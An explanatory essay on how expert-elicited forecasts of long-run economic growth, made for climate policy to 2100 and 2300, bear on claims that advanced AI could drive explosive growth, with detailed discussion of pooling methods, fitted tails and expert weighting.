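# What expert forecasts of economic growth over centuries can say about advanced AI

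## Growth rates, expert elicitation and the question about AI

Long-run growth forecasts are estimates of how fast output or income will rise over decades or centuries. Few governments or firms need forecasts that reach past the middle of the century, but climate economists do. They have twice asked small panels of economists for probability distributions of growth, once to 2100 and once to 2300. They used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgments.

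Some researchers expect AI that can do most human work to push growth far above anything on record. These distributions of growth to 2100 or 2300 have since drawn interest as a possible independent check on that expectation. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) reasoned that if economic extrapolation gave strong reasons to think world output will grow about 3% a year until 2100, it would rule out AI that transforms growth this century. Can a distribution that economists drew up for climate policy support this kind of argument?

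### Why climate policy needs growth to 2300

Carbon dioxide emitted today stays in the air and does damage for centuries. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to write fuel-economy standards for cars and emissions rules for power plants.

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how analysts calculate the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide. They run a linked model of the economy and the climate twice, once as a baseline and once with a small extra pulse of the gas. They discount the difference in damages in every later year to a present value, add up the results, and divide by the number of tons in the pulse. Because the gas lasts so long, the sum has to cover 200 to 300 years, but nearly all projections of economic growth stopped at 2100.

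Growth enters this sum in several places. It affects how much the world emits. A larger economy also has more to lose, and the usual money value of a death rises with income per person. Growth affects the discount rate as well. In the standard formula, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, the discount rate is

r = ρ + ηg

where ρ is plain impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Faster growth therefore makes future damages bigger and at the same time reduces the weight they get today. If damages rise in proportion to income and η equals 1, the two effects cancel. If η is above 1, the discounting wins, and a future of enormous wealth adds little to the social cost of carbon. A climate analyst who uses such a value can afford to be rough about the very high end of the growth distribution.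 Anyone who wants to learn about AI from the same distribution cannot, since the very high end is the part that matters.

### What compounding does over 280 years

Income that grows at a yearly rate g, written as a fraction, is multiplied by (1 + g)^n after n years. Over a few years, the total growth is close to the sum of the yearly rates, but over centuries it is much larger, as the following multiples of 2020 income show.

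| Growth per year | By 2050 (30 years) | By 2100 (80 years) | By 2300 (280 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 2% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 256 |
| 4.4% | 3.6 | 31 | 172,000 |

In the survey to 2300 run by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, the panel gave long-run growth only about a 1-in-100 chance of falling below 1% a year and the same chance of rising above 4.4%. If a person has an income of $50,000, the equivalent person 280 years later would have about $810,000 at 1% growth, about $12.8 million at 2%, and more than $8 billion at 4.4%.

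Small differences in annual growth thus become very large over time. *Understanding AI and productivity*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), considers a rise in annual US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. After a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. If the extra 0.7 percentage points lasted for 280 years, GDP per person would be nearly seven times what it would otherwise have been.

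It also matters whether a growth rate refers to total GDP or GDP per capita. Total GDP grows when there are more people or when each person produces more, and its growth rate is roughly the sum of the two rates. According to the textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*, world population grew 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1800 and output per person perhaps 0.15%, so more than half of the very slow growth in world output came from population growth. GDP per capita growth is only the yearly percentage rise in output per person, after inflation.

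World growth also differs from growth at the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes. Economists usually use the United States or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to represent the frontier. A poor country can grow quickly for decades by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, while frontier countries have to wait for new ones. Growth in gross world product, the total output of all countries in a year, therefore combines frontier growth with catch-up growth and population growth, and it can speed up when frontier growth does not.

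### Percentiles, scenarios and conditional forecasts

Panels of this kind state their beliefs as percentiles, also called quantiles. Each percentile is a value that the expert thinks the true answer has a given chance of falling below. An expert whose 95th percentile for average growth to 2100 is 4% sees a 1-in-20 chance of growth above 4%. The 50th percentile is the median, and the extreme low and high ends of the distribution are its tails. An expert normally gives only three or five percentiles. Analysts then fit a smooth curve through these points, and its shape beyond the lowest and highest points depends mostly on the analysts' choices.

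In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies advised the government on the social cost of carbon. According to Rennert and colleagues, the committee doubted that statistical models built only on historical data could capture how much growth might vary over centuries, and it recommended supplementing them with formal expert elicitation.

Until then the government had used scenarios. Unlike a forecast, a scenario describes a possible path without giving its probability. The US working group on the social cost of carbon took five scenarios from a modeling exercise whose organizers had not assigned them probabilities. It extended each to 2300 by assuming that growth would fall in a straight line to zero, then weighted all five equally. The committee found no stated rationale for either choice.

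Writing on AI and growth is also full of scenarios. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a historical trend of 2.07% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year for a decade. In another, growth climbs steadily to 18% a year by 2045 and stays there. One of the predictions the paper draws on is for growth of 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Climate modelers have begun to include AI too. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI-driven productivity growth to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. Such exercises help researchers work out what would follow from a given growth path, but they can't establish how likely that path is.

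A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event happens and gives probabilities for what comes after. Economists who study AI already commonly make such assumptions without giving the probabilities. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that they told the contributors to a September 2025 conference to suspend disbelief, take very powerful AI as given, and reason from there.

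To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, we also need the probability of the event. Suppose an economist thinks AI of that kind has a 10% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of making growth extraordinarily fast. Leaving other causes aside, the overall chance of such growth is 10% × 20%, or 2%. Although the economist takes this possibility seriously, it can lie entirely above the 95th percentile of their forecast, where a survey that collected no higher percentiles would miss it.

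### How fast is "explosive"?

Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent pace. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. World population now grows by less than 1% a year, so almost all of the increase would have to come from higher output per person.

*Explosive growth from AI automation: A review of the arguments* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds after disasters. If a war halved output and it then grew by 40% the next year, it would still be at only 70% of its old peak.

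"Transformative AI" has a less settled meaning. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, later defined it as AI that drives world output to grow about 20–30% a year. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a much lower threshold in a 2025 research agenda. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they require total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain) to grow at three to five times its historical average rate. In the United States that average has been a little over 1% a year since the 1950s, so their threshold is perhaps 4–6.5%. An economy could pass it while growing far more slowly than Cotra's definition requires. Cotra's definition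 is easier to compare with a growth forecast because it is stated as a growth rate of output.

Comparing them is difficult, however, because explosive growth is defined by growth in single years, while the climate surveys covered income over long periods, which gives only an average rate. If income multiplies by M over n years, the average annual growth rate is M^(1/n) − 1, and a short burst of growth affects it less as n increases.

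If income per person in the OECD grows 30% a year for one decade before 2050 and 2% in every other year, average annual growth from 2020 is 10.6% to 2050, 5.1% to 2100 and 2.9% to 2300. The last figure is well below the 4.4% that the panel for 2300 thought growth had a 1-in-100 chance of exceeding. Growth of 30% would have to last about 27 years to raise the 280-year average to 4.4%. A low ceiling on the average to 2300 is therefore weak evidence against a decade of explosive growth, while the same ceiling on the average to 2100 is much stronger evidence. This doesn't show that the panel had such a decade in mind, because growth slightly faster than in the twentieth century would also average 2.9%.

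### Two records that disagree

Behind every long-run forecast stands some stretch of the past, and for growth the choice of stretch makes an unusual difference.

Recent growth at the economic frontier has been steady. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) puts US growth in GDP per person at around 2% a year for nearly 150 years, with GDP per person rising from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Growth averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.5% from 1950 to 1973, and 1.82% over the following two decades. Income per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak. Despite these variations, the whole series lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

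Growth has not been steady over longer periods. Jones also gives figures for Western Europe and the United States together since the year 1. The last column below combines the other two rates.

| Period | Growth of GDP per person, % a year | Growth of population, % a year | Growth of total output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
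| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 2.3 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 2.7 |

World output shows the same pattern over a longer span. In the estimates Davidson uses, which go back ten thousand years, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Economists call growth super-exponential when its percentage rate rises over time.

A forecaster who starts from steady 2% annual growth expects Americans to be about five times as rich in 2100 as in 2020, and considers 30% annual growth absurd. One who starts from the longer record sees that the growth rate has already risen tenfold twice, and has no obvious reason to rule out another such increase. However, the older figures are far less reliable, and the period of steady growth is the one most like the present.

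But it is unclear what the steady period shows about new technology. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, points out that electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all arrived during that period without lifting US growth above its trend, which is a reason to doubt that AI will. Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed without a major invention every few decades. In that case, those inventions helped sustain the 2% growth rate, and AI may be the next to do so. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, cites the same 150 years of stable growth and calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

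## The 2018 survey of economists on growth to 2100

Neither of these records includes probabilities. In 2014 a team of climate economists began asking growth experts for some. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) reports the results alongside the team's own statistical forecast. In 2021 Davidson looked for expert opinion on growth to 2100 and found no more recent or comprehensive survey. Davidson took the survey as support for continued steady growth, but added three caveats.

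### Experts and questions

*Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2013), a set of slides on the survey's design, lists only one earlier survey of uncertainty about long-run growth, which Nordhaus sent to seven economists in 1995 and never published. The 1995 survey covered four periods, the last from 2100 to 2200, and the median answers averaged 2.2% a year. Christensen concluded from it, among other things, that experts may prefer to think in growth rates rather than income levels, and that "outliers may be important".

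Christensen considered several pools of respondents, including specialists in growth, trade and development; climate-economy modelers; and a standing panel of economists at Chicago's Booth School of Business. The team eventually asked leading economists to nominate respondents. It sent the questionnaire to 25 growth experts starting in the summer of 2014, and a year later 11 had returned complete distributions to 2100.

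Each expert gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts for average annual growth in real GDP per person, for 2010–2050 and for 2010–2100. The questions covered the world, the United States, China, and three groups of countries with high, middle and low incomes. The 2013 design divided these groups at incomes of $30,000 and $2,000 per person a year. Before answering, the experts saw charts of growth from 1900 to 2000 and did a warm-up exercise meant to make them aware of their overconfidence. They also forecast growth for the coming year, estimated how much large positive or negative shocks could change long-run growth, explained their reasoning and rated their own expertise.

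To pool the answers, the team averaged the experts' 10th percentiles, then their 25th percentiles, and so on, and fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the five averages. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), a presentation of the first eleven responses, gives this curve a mean of 2.29% and a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points. About two-thirds of a normal curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The team also fitted a separate curve to each expert's answers and averaged the means and standard deviations, which gave almost the same result, 2.30% and 1.17 points.

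### What the panel expected

In the published paper, Christensen and colleagues put median growth in world GDP per person at 2.1% a year for 2010–2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An earlier version, *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2016), reported 2.06%. With a panel this small, a slight difference between versions is unsurprising.

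A normal distribution with these published values puts half of its probability between about 1.4% and 2.8%, and gives a 1-in-10 chance of growth above 3.5%. Compounding turns these differences in growth into large differences in income by 2100. At 2.1% a year, income per person in 2100 would be 6.5 times its 2010 level. If growth were one standard deviation lower, it would be 2.4 times that level, and if growth were one standard deviation higher, 17 times.

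The statistical forecast in the same paper uses a low-frequency method, which sets aside booms and recessions and works only with the slow movements in past growth. Its range, like the panel's, was considerably wider than the one climate studies had been using. This agreement is some reassurance that the panel had not exaggerated ordinary uncertainty. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the experts had the growth record of the twentieth century in front of them and the statistical method also learns from past growth. If a new technology breaks the historical pattern, both could miss it. (Other economists later took the statistical approach further, with a model of individual countries.)

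The main result for climate policy was that the wider range of growth implied a more than 35% probability that emissions concentrations would exceed those in RCP 8.5, the most severe standard scenario, according to *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), a University of Illinois press release. The result assumes no serious climate policy. It doesn't depend on extraordinary growth. If growth alone decided the outcome, a 35% chance of exceeding the scenario would correspond to average growth above roughly 2.5% a year.

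In ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects*, Gillingham called it worrying that a "very high" growth scenario was much more likely than many climate scientists had anticipated. Readers interested in AI could misread "very high", which in a distribution centered on 2.1% means something like 3.5% or 4%.

A commentary published with the paper welcomed it as an important step forward, mainly because of its method. The commentary argued that climate scientists had led the way in expressing uncertainty as probability distributions, while fields such as energy forecasting had been slower to do so. This is a good reason to prefer the survey to scenarios without probabilities, but it doesn't show how far to trust the extreme ends of the distribution.

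### What averaging does to disagreement

The pooled curve hides large differences between the experts. In the 2015 presentation, the Modeling Uncertainty Project lists the normal curve that best fits each of the eleven experts' forecasts. Expert 4 has a mean of 2.34% and a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and so is nearly certain that growth over ninety years will average between 2% and 2.7%. Expert 6 has almost the same mean, 2.18%, but a standard deviation twelve times as large. The means also differ widely, with Expert 1 at 0.6% and Expert 9 at 4.3%.

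Averaging experts' percentiles hides much of their disagreement. Suppose one expert's 10th and 90th percentiles are 1% and 2%, and another's are 4% and 5%. The averages are 2.5% and 3.5%. Both experts consider this range unlikely, and it is no wider than either of their own. Averaging the probabilities they give to each outcome would instead produce a range from a little over 1% to a little under 5%.

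Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on combining expert judgments, analyzed the difference. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, names the 2018 survey as an example of percentile averaging. If an analyst averages probabilities, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the combined distribution is

combined variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

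The second term grows as the experts' forecasts diverge. Averaging percentiles drops this term, so the pooled uncertainty is the same whether or not the experts agree.

For the eleven fitted curves, the two terms are about 1.75 and 0.72. Their sum is 2.48, which gives a standard deviation of 1.57 points rather than 1.15. The difference is larger in the tail. The team's pooled curve from 2015 gives a 0.9% chance that growth to 2100 will average more than 5%, whereas averaging the experts' probabilities gives 4.7%. Expert 9 alone accounts for more than half of the higher figure. The pooling method largely hid the possibility of such fast growth, whether Expert 9 had seen something the others missed or was too optimistic.

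Cooke also checked the two methods against 49 earlier studies, on subjects from ice sheets to hemophilia, in which experts had answered some questions with known answers. At the 5% significance level, the percentile averages failed a test of statistical accuracy in 28 studies, while averages of probabilities failed in only 2. These results give a general reason to suspect that the published range is too narrow, though they don't show how a forecast for 2100 will turn out.

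Another survey published in 2018, of experts on discounting, also included a question about growth. It was designed to find out why economists disagree about the discount rate, which an earlier survey by the economist Martin Weitzman had left unexplained, so it included separate questions about the parts of Ramsey's formula, such as future growth. It collected best guesses, which show how far experts disagree but not how uncertain each expert is. Among the eleven growth experts, this individual uncertainty was larger than the disagreement. The average expert's own curve has a standard deviation of 1.17 points, while the fitted means have one of 0.85.

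### How a fitted curve creates the tail

The experts gave no percentile above the 90th. An answer of 3.5% for that percentile means a 10% chance of growth above 3.5%, but all of that chance could be for growth just above 3.5%, or much of it could be for growth of 10% or 20%. Davidson notes that the answers are strictly compatible with a 9% probability of explosive growth, but doubts that the experts had anything like this in mind.

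Analysts need a complete distribution for their climate models, so they choose a curve. The next table compares two symmetric curves, both with a median of 2.1% and a 90th percentile of 3.5%. One is a normal distribution, and the other is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar bell shape but tails that thin out much more slowly.

| | Normal curve | Student's t curve |
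|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Chance of average growth above 5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Chance of average growth above 10% | less than 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 700 |

An expert who rounds answers to the nearest tenth of a percentage point could have meant either curve, but the probabilities the two curves give for average growth above 10% differ by a factor of more than a billion. Nothing in the survey favors one curve over the other, so the very low probability in the first column comes from the analysts' choice of a normal distribution.

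The Modeling Uncertainty Project tested that choice by comparing the answers with a normal curve, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The project concluded that all but two of the experts' distributions were approximately normal. However, the reported gaps match a comparison with the standard normal curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rather than with the curves fitted to the experts. For instance, Expert 4's lowest answer should have been about 2.1%. The standard normal curve has 98.3% of its area below 2.1, and the presentation reports a gap of 0.983. This comparison doesn't measure how well the fitted curves match the answers. The plotted answers do lie near the fitted curves, but the five points are all between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they show a close fit only in the middle of the distribution.

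Davidson reports that normal curves would put the probability of explosive growth far below 1%. That depends on how long such growth lasts, because the curves describe average annual growth over ninety years. Suppose income per person grows 30% a year for some period before 2100 and 2% in every other year since 2010. If the period lasts twenty years, the average is 7.6%, and the chance of an average that high is less than one in a million under the published curve. If it lasts ten years, the average is 4.8%, and the chance is about 0.7%. If it lasts five years, the average is only 3.4%, and the chance is about 12%. Nearly all of that 12% presumably reflects ordinary fast growth rather than explosive growth starting in the 2090s. The survey is therefore evidence against a long period of explosive growth, but almost no evidence about a short one late in the century.

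Davidson also writes that every expert was 90% sure average growth would stay below 5%. But the 90th percentile of Expert 9's fitted curve in the 2015 presentation is about 5.8%. The expert's actual answer may have been lower than the fitted value, or it may have changed before publication. Either way, 5% was not far outside what the most optimistic respondent considered possible.

### Davidson's caveats

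One of Davidson's caveats is that the respondents did not specialize in this type of forecast. On average they rated their own expertise at 5.99 out of 10, where 5 stood for someone who has studied the subject without specializing in it and 10 for a leading expert. That is modest for a panel nominated by leading economists, but it is hard to see whom else the team should have asked. Almost nobody forecasts growth over a century as a main occupation, and Christensen had found only one earlier survey. A more serious weakness is that the team couldn't check the experts' skill. It had asked them to forecast the next year's growth, but success at that mostly reflects knowledge of the business cycle. The lack of expertise is also a reason to widen the forecast distributions at both ends, though by itself it doesn't make explosive growth more likely than the panel thought.

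Davidson's objection to the prompts is stronger. The experts received growth data for 1900–2000 and a warm-up question about recent US growth, but nothing about the acceleration over earlier millennia or about mechanisms, such as advanced AI, that might cause another. The team knew that the longer record was more variable. In its 2015 presentation, it calculated that century-long growth rates from 1000 to 2000 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 1.15 in the pooled forecast, and noted that the experts' projections resembled recent history more than distant history.

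If a longer chart had left the median at 2.1% but raised the standard deviation to 1.5 points, the chance of average growth above 5% would have risen from 0.4% to 2.7%. The chance of growth above 10% would have stayed below one in a million, because the curve would still be normal. Economists who study growth also know that it was slow before 1800, so the chart can't have been their only source. Information about AI might have mattered more. The team's presentation lists new technologies among the unsettled questions about productivity, but the eleven distributions were complete by July 2015, long before AI systems could do the work they do now, and no one has asked the same people the same questions since.

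The remaining caveat is that the survey's percentile questions did not cover outcomes the experts considered less than 10% likely. The questionnaire did ask about the size of positive shocks and invited explanations, so an expert who took an AI-driven acceleration seriously could have described it there. Davidson's statement that the experts had no opportunity to comment on such outcomes is therefore slightly too strong. But these answers did not enter the pooled distribution, and the team never asked how probable the largest shocks were. Better-informed experts answering the same five percentile questions would have left the same gap.

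## The Resources for the Future survey of growth to 2300

Christensen's team had stopped at 2100 and at the 90th percentile. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at Resources for the Future (RFF) interviewed ten economists about income as far ahead as 2300, and asked for values that income had only a 1-in-100 chance of exceeding. They also tested how well each economist judged uncertainty, and used the results to weight the forecasts.

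### The advice behind the survey

RFF was following the advice of the National Academies committee on the social cost of carbon in *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017). The committee first looked at the scenarios climate analysts already had. Of 263 baseline scenarios to 2100 in the library of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, only three had GDP growing by less than 1.2% or more than 2.4% a year. Actual growth has varied far more.

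The committee then tried a low-frequency statistical method like the one in the 2018 paper. World data for 1950–2010 gave mean growth in GDP per person of 2.2% a year to 2300, with a 90% range of 0.3% to 4.0%. Data for 25 countries going back to 1870 gave a mean of 1.4% and a range of −0.8% to 3.2%. Income per person in 2300 would be nearly ten times higher at the first mean than at the second, and the committee was unsure which record was the better guide.

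Both forecasts assume that growth will keep following the same random process as in the past. The committee called this a very strong assumption, since its forecast periods were two to nearly five times as long as the data behind them. It described expert elicitation as "the only practical way to relax that assumption". The survey is relevant to AI because economists can imagine a new kind of growth, which a statistical model fitted to the years since 1870 cannot produce. The committee seems to have been thinking more about slowdowns. It cited population aging and resource constraints as reasons the historical pattern might not last for centuries.

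It recommended asking economists how to adjust the statistical projections, particularly after 2100. RFF's researchers instead asked for complete distributions. They told the economists that they would combine the answers with a statistical model, but did not show them the model's results. They asked only about the OECD, which represented the economic frontier, because asking about each country separately would have taken too long and could not have captured how countries' economies move together.

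### Ten economists and eleven test questions

The team planned to interview about fifteen experts nominated by their peers, and ten took part. One was Robert Gordon, known for arguing that the fastest US growth is over. Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones had all published on automation or AI by then, so at least some of the panel were familiar with the idea that machines might change growth. The other six were Melissa Dell, Lant Pritchett, Jean Chateau, Pietro Peretto, Mun Ho and Dominique van der Mensbrugghe. The team published the names but not who gave which answers.

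Each interview took about two hours by video. It began with four practice questions, on Saudi Arabia's economic growth and how much it varied, and on how many days it took to start a business in poor and in rich countries. The economists gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each and then learned the true values, which was meant to alert them to overconfidence. Eleven calibration questions followed. The analysts knew the answers, and the economists had to estimate them without looking anything up.

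| Subject | Asked about | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average GDP growth, 1980–2017 | China, South Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa | 3 |
| Year-to-year variability of that growth | The same three | 3 |
| Average error of the US Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts | United States, 1992–2011 | 1 |
| Cost of starting a business, relative to income per person, 2018 | Low-income and high-income countries | 2 |
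| Days needed to enforce a contract in court, 2018 | Low-income and high-income countries | 2 |

In the last part, the economists gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for OECD GDP per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They could now consult outside sources. They also had a spreadsheet of OECD income and growth from 1915 to 2014, which again covered about a century and did not show the earlier acceleration in growth.

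The team asked for income levels, although Christensen had found that experts may prefer to think in growth rates. The spreadsheet converted one into the other, and the instructions encouraged the economists to watch the levels. The focus on levels could have affected the upper percentiles in two ways. Some economists may have lowered their answers when they saw that a growth rate of 4% or 5%, which looks modest, converts to billions of dollars per person. But a burst of growth that later fades is easier to express as a level than as one average rate.

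### How the classical model turns answers into weights

The team scored the eleven answers with Roger Cooke's classical model, which treats every expert as a statistical hypothesis to be tested and gives each expert two scores.

The first is statistical accuracy. An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the intervals in those proportions. For eleven questions, about ten true values should lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles, with roughly half of them on each side of the median. The mismatch between what the expert stated and what happened is

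I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the stated probability of interval i and sᵢ is the share of true values that fell into it. For a well-calibrated expert, 2 × 11 × I roughly follows a known distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would, by bad luck, show a mismatch at least this large. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

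Expert 1 scored 0.706. The formula gives this result when one true value lies outside the expert's 90% ranges and the other ten split evenly around the medians. With only 11 questions, each additional value outside the ranges lowers the score sharply. If two true values fall outside on the same side and the rest split as evenly as possible, the score is 0.31. With three it is 0.08, and with four about 0.01.

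An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so the second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ones. It compares the expert's distribution for each question with a flat distribution over an interval that contains all the experts' answers and the true value. Rennert and colleagues note that halving this score corresponds very roughly to doubling the width of the 90% ranges.

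An expert's combined score is their accuracy score multiplied by their informativeness score. In this panel the highest accuracy score was more than 2,000 times the lowest, while informativeness varied only about fourfold, so accuracy largely determines the combined score. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. The cut-off is needed to ensure that experts who want the highest expected long-run score can do no better than to state their real beliefs. The theory doesn't fix the cut-off's value, and the team chose 0.05, the conventional level for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

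Expert 1's published scores, 0.706 and 0.673, have a product of 0.475. The products for the six experts above the cut-off add up to 1.586, so Expert 1's weight is 0.475 divided by 1.586, or 0.30.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.673 | 0.475 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.829 | 0.331 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.894 | below cut-off | 0 |
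| 4 | 0.197 | 0.659 | 0.130 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 1.094 | 0.235 | 0.148 |
| 6 | 0.327 | 1.131 | 0.370 | 0.233 |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.087 | below cut-off | 0 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.727 | below cut-off | 0 |

The table lists only nine of the ten experts because one declined to answer the calibration questions. Six of the nine received nonzero weight, a high share for a panel of this kind. The weights in the table use each expert's average informativeness, but in the actual calculation both informativeness and the resulting weights varied by variable.

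The team decided against using the cut-off that gave the combined forecast the best score, because Expert 1 would then have received all the weight and the result would have depended on only one of the nine experts. With the cut-off at 0.05, leaving out any one expert changes the combined forecast by much less than the experts differ from one another.

### Do the test questions measure the right skill?

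The survey weights economists' forecasts for 2300 by how well they estimate quantities such as the cost of registering a company. The researchers reasoned that the test questions should come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts know but the experts don't. The analysts also use the experts' scores to check the combined forecast. Cooke and others have found in many earlier panels that weighting by performance usually beats equal weighting.

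The combined forecasts passed the check, with an accuracy score of 0.492 for the performance-weighted combination and 0.37 for the equal-weighted one. Under the scoring formula, these scores imply that all eleven true values fell inside the combined 90% ranges, when about ten should have. The combined ranges were therefore wide enough for questions of this type, and perhaps slightly too wide. Christensen's team had no comparable evidence.

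But the eleven questions test how well experts judge their own ignorance about recent facts. None covers more than 38 years, and none is about the frontier's own growth or the effects of a new technology. An economist could answer all eleven with well-judged ranges and still be far too sure that the next three centuries will resemble the last one. Better questions are hard to find, because growth economists already know how fast the United States grew over the past 150 years, and no one has yet seen a second industrial revolution. Removing any one question barely changed the combined forecast, so no single question drives it, but that doesn't show whether the set as a whole is relevant.

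The differences in weight are also partly due to luck. Experts 1 and 4 are almost equally informative, but Expert 1 has more than three times the weight. According to the formula, none of the true values fell outside Expert 4's 90% ranges. Expert 4 lost points because the true values split eight to three around the medians, but eleven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven nearly a quarter of the time. Rennert and colleagues point out that the difference between accuracy scores of 0.4 and 0.5 is unimportant, while the difference between 0.4 and 0.008 is important. The cut-off makes good use of that distinction, but the weights above it are proportional to the scores, so unimportant differences in accuracy still change the weights.

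The team also tested whether luck could explain the differences between the experts' scores. It shuffled the answers randomly among the experts 1,000 times, which removes any lasting differences between people, and compared these artificial panels with the real one. The real experts differed in informativeness by far more than shuffling could explain, so some people consistently give narrower ranges than others. For accuracy, about 70% of the shuffled panels had a wider spread of scores than the real panel. The real panel's lowest accuracy score was worse than the lowest in 91% of the shuffled panels, which is suggestive but short of the team's 95% threshold for significance. The team concludes that chance does not explain the differences in performance. This is well supported for informativeness, but the evidence is thin for accuracy, which matters more for the weights.

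Weighting the experts by performance gives a lower median forecast than weighting them equally in all four years. The difference is larger for this century than for the next two, and the medians are almost the same by 2300.

### What the panel expected

To combine the forecasts, the team fitted a flexible curve (a Johnson SU distribution) to each economist's five percentiles for each year. It then averaged the probabilities these curves gave each income level, using either equal weights or the weights from the scoring. Unlike the percentile averaging in the 2018 survey, this method keeps the experts' disagreement in the final range. The fitted curves also affect the extremes less here, because the economists stated the 1st and 99th percentiles directly.

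Rennert and colleagues report that most of the panel thought long-run growth would probably be slower than over the past hundred years. The economists disagreed considerably about the uncertainty around that central view, and some of the widest ranges came from those who had explicitly allowed for events that are absent from the historical record or only partly visible in it. Rennert and colleagues described the panel's median growth as much lower than the statistical model's. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) reports median growth in world GDP per person of 0.88% a year to 2300, after the team combined the panel's forecasts with the model's.

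The combined 1st and 99th percentiles for average growth to 2300 are −0.6% and 4.4% a year, the figures used earlier to illustrate compounding. Rennert and colleagues also give the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the performance-weighted forecast, which are −0.88% and 5.1%. The upper tail is thicker than that of a normal distribution, which would put the 99.5th percentile at 4.7% or 4.8% if it had the same 99th percentile and a median between 1% and 2%. The panel gave a 1-in-100 chance to average growth above 4.4% for 280 years, although no country in the Maddison Project's data, a standard collection of historical income estimates, has averaged more than 3% growth in GDP per person over a hundred years.

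The economists named the main causes behind their low and high percentiles, choosing from a list that they could add to. They most often attributed low growth to climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises. They most often attributed high growth to rapid advances in technology, followed by regional cooperation and progress in medical science. Many also expected high growth to come with breakthroughs in clean energy that would cut emissions dramatically.

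The forecasts were to serve as a baseline from which other researchers would subtract climate damage, so any damage already included would count twice. The team therefore asked the economists to imagine that greenhouse gases had no effect on the climate and that governments adopted no climate policies, and to revise their percentiles if this made a significant difference. Two of the ten supplied revised figures. Several others said that climate change was a major reason for their low percentiles, but that it was too entangled with other causes to remove systematically. The proposed changes were generally minor.

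### The expert whose answers were dropped

One economist's percentiles allowed for events that would end civilization worldwide, and the team left those answers out of the final results. Rennert and colleagues give three reasons: such events were outside the survey's scope, they conflicted with the assumptions of US federal policy analysis, and they "unreasonably distorted the combined distributions toward extreme values".

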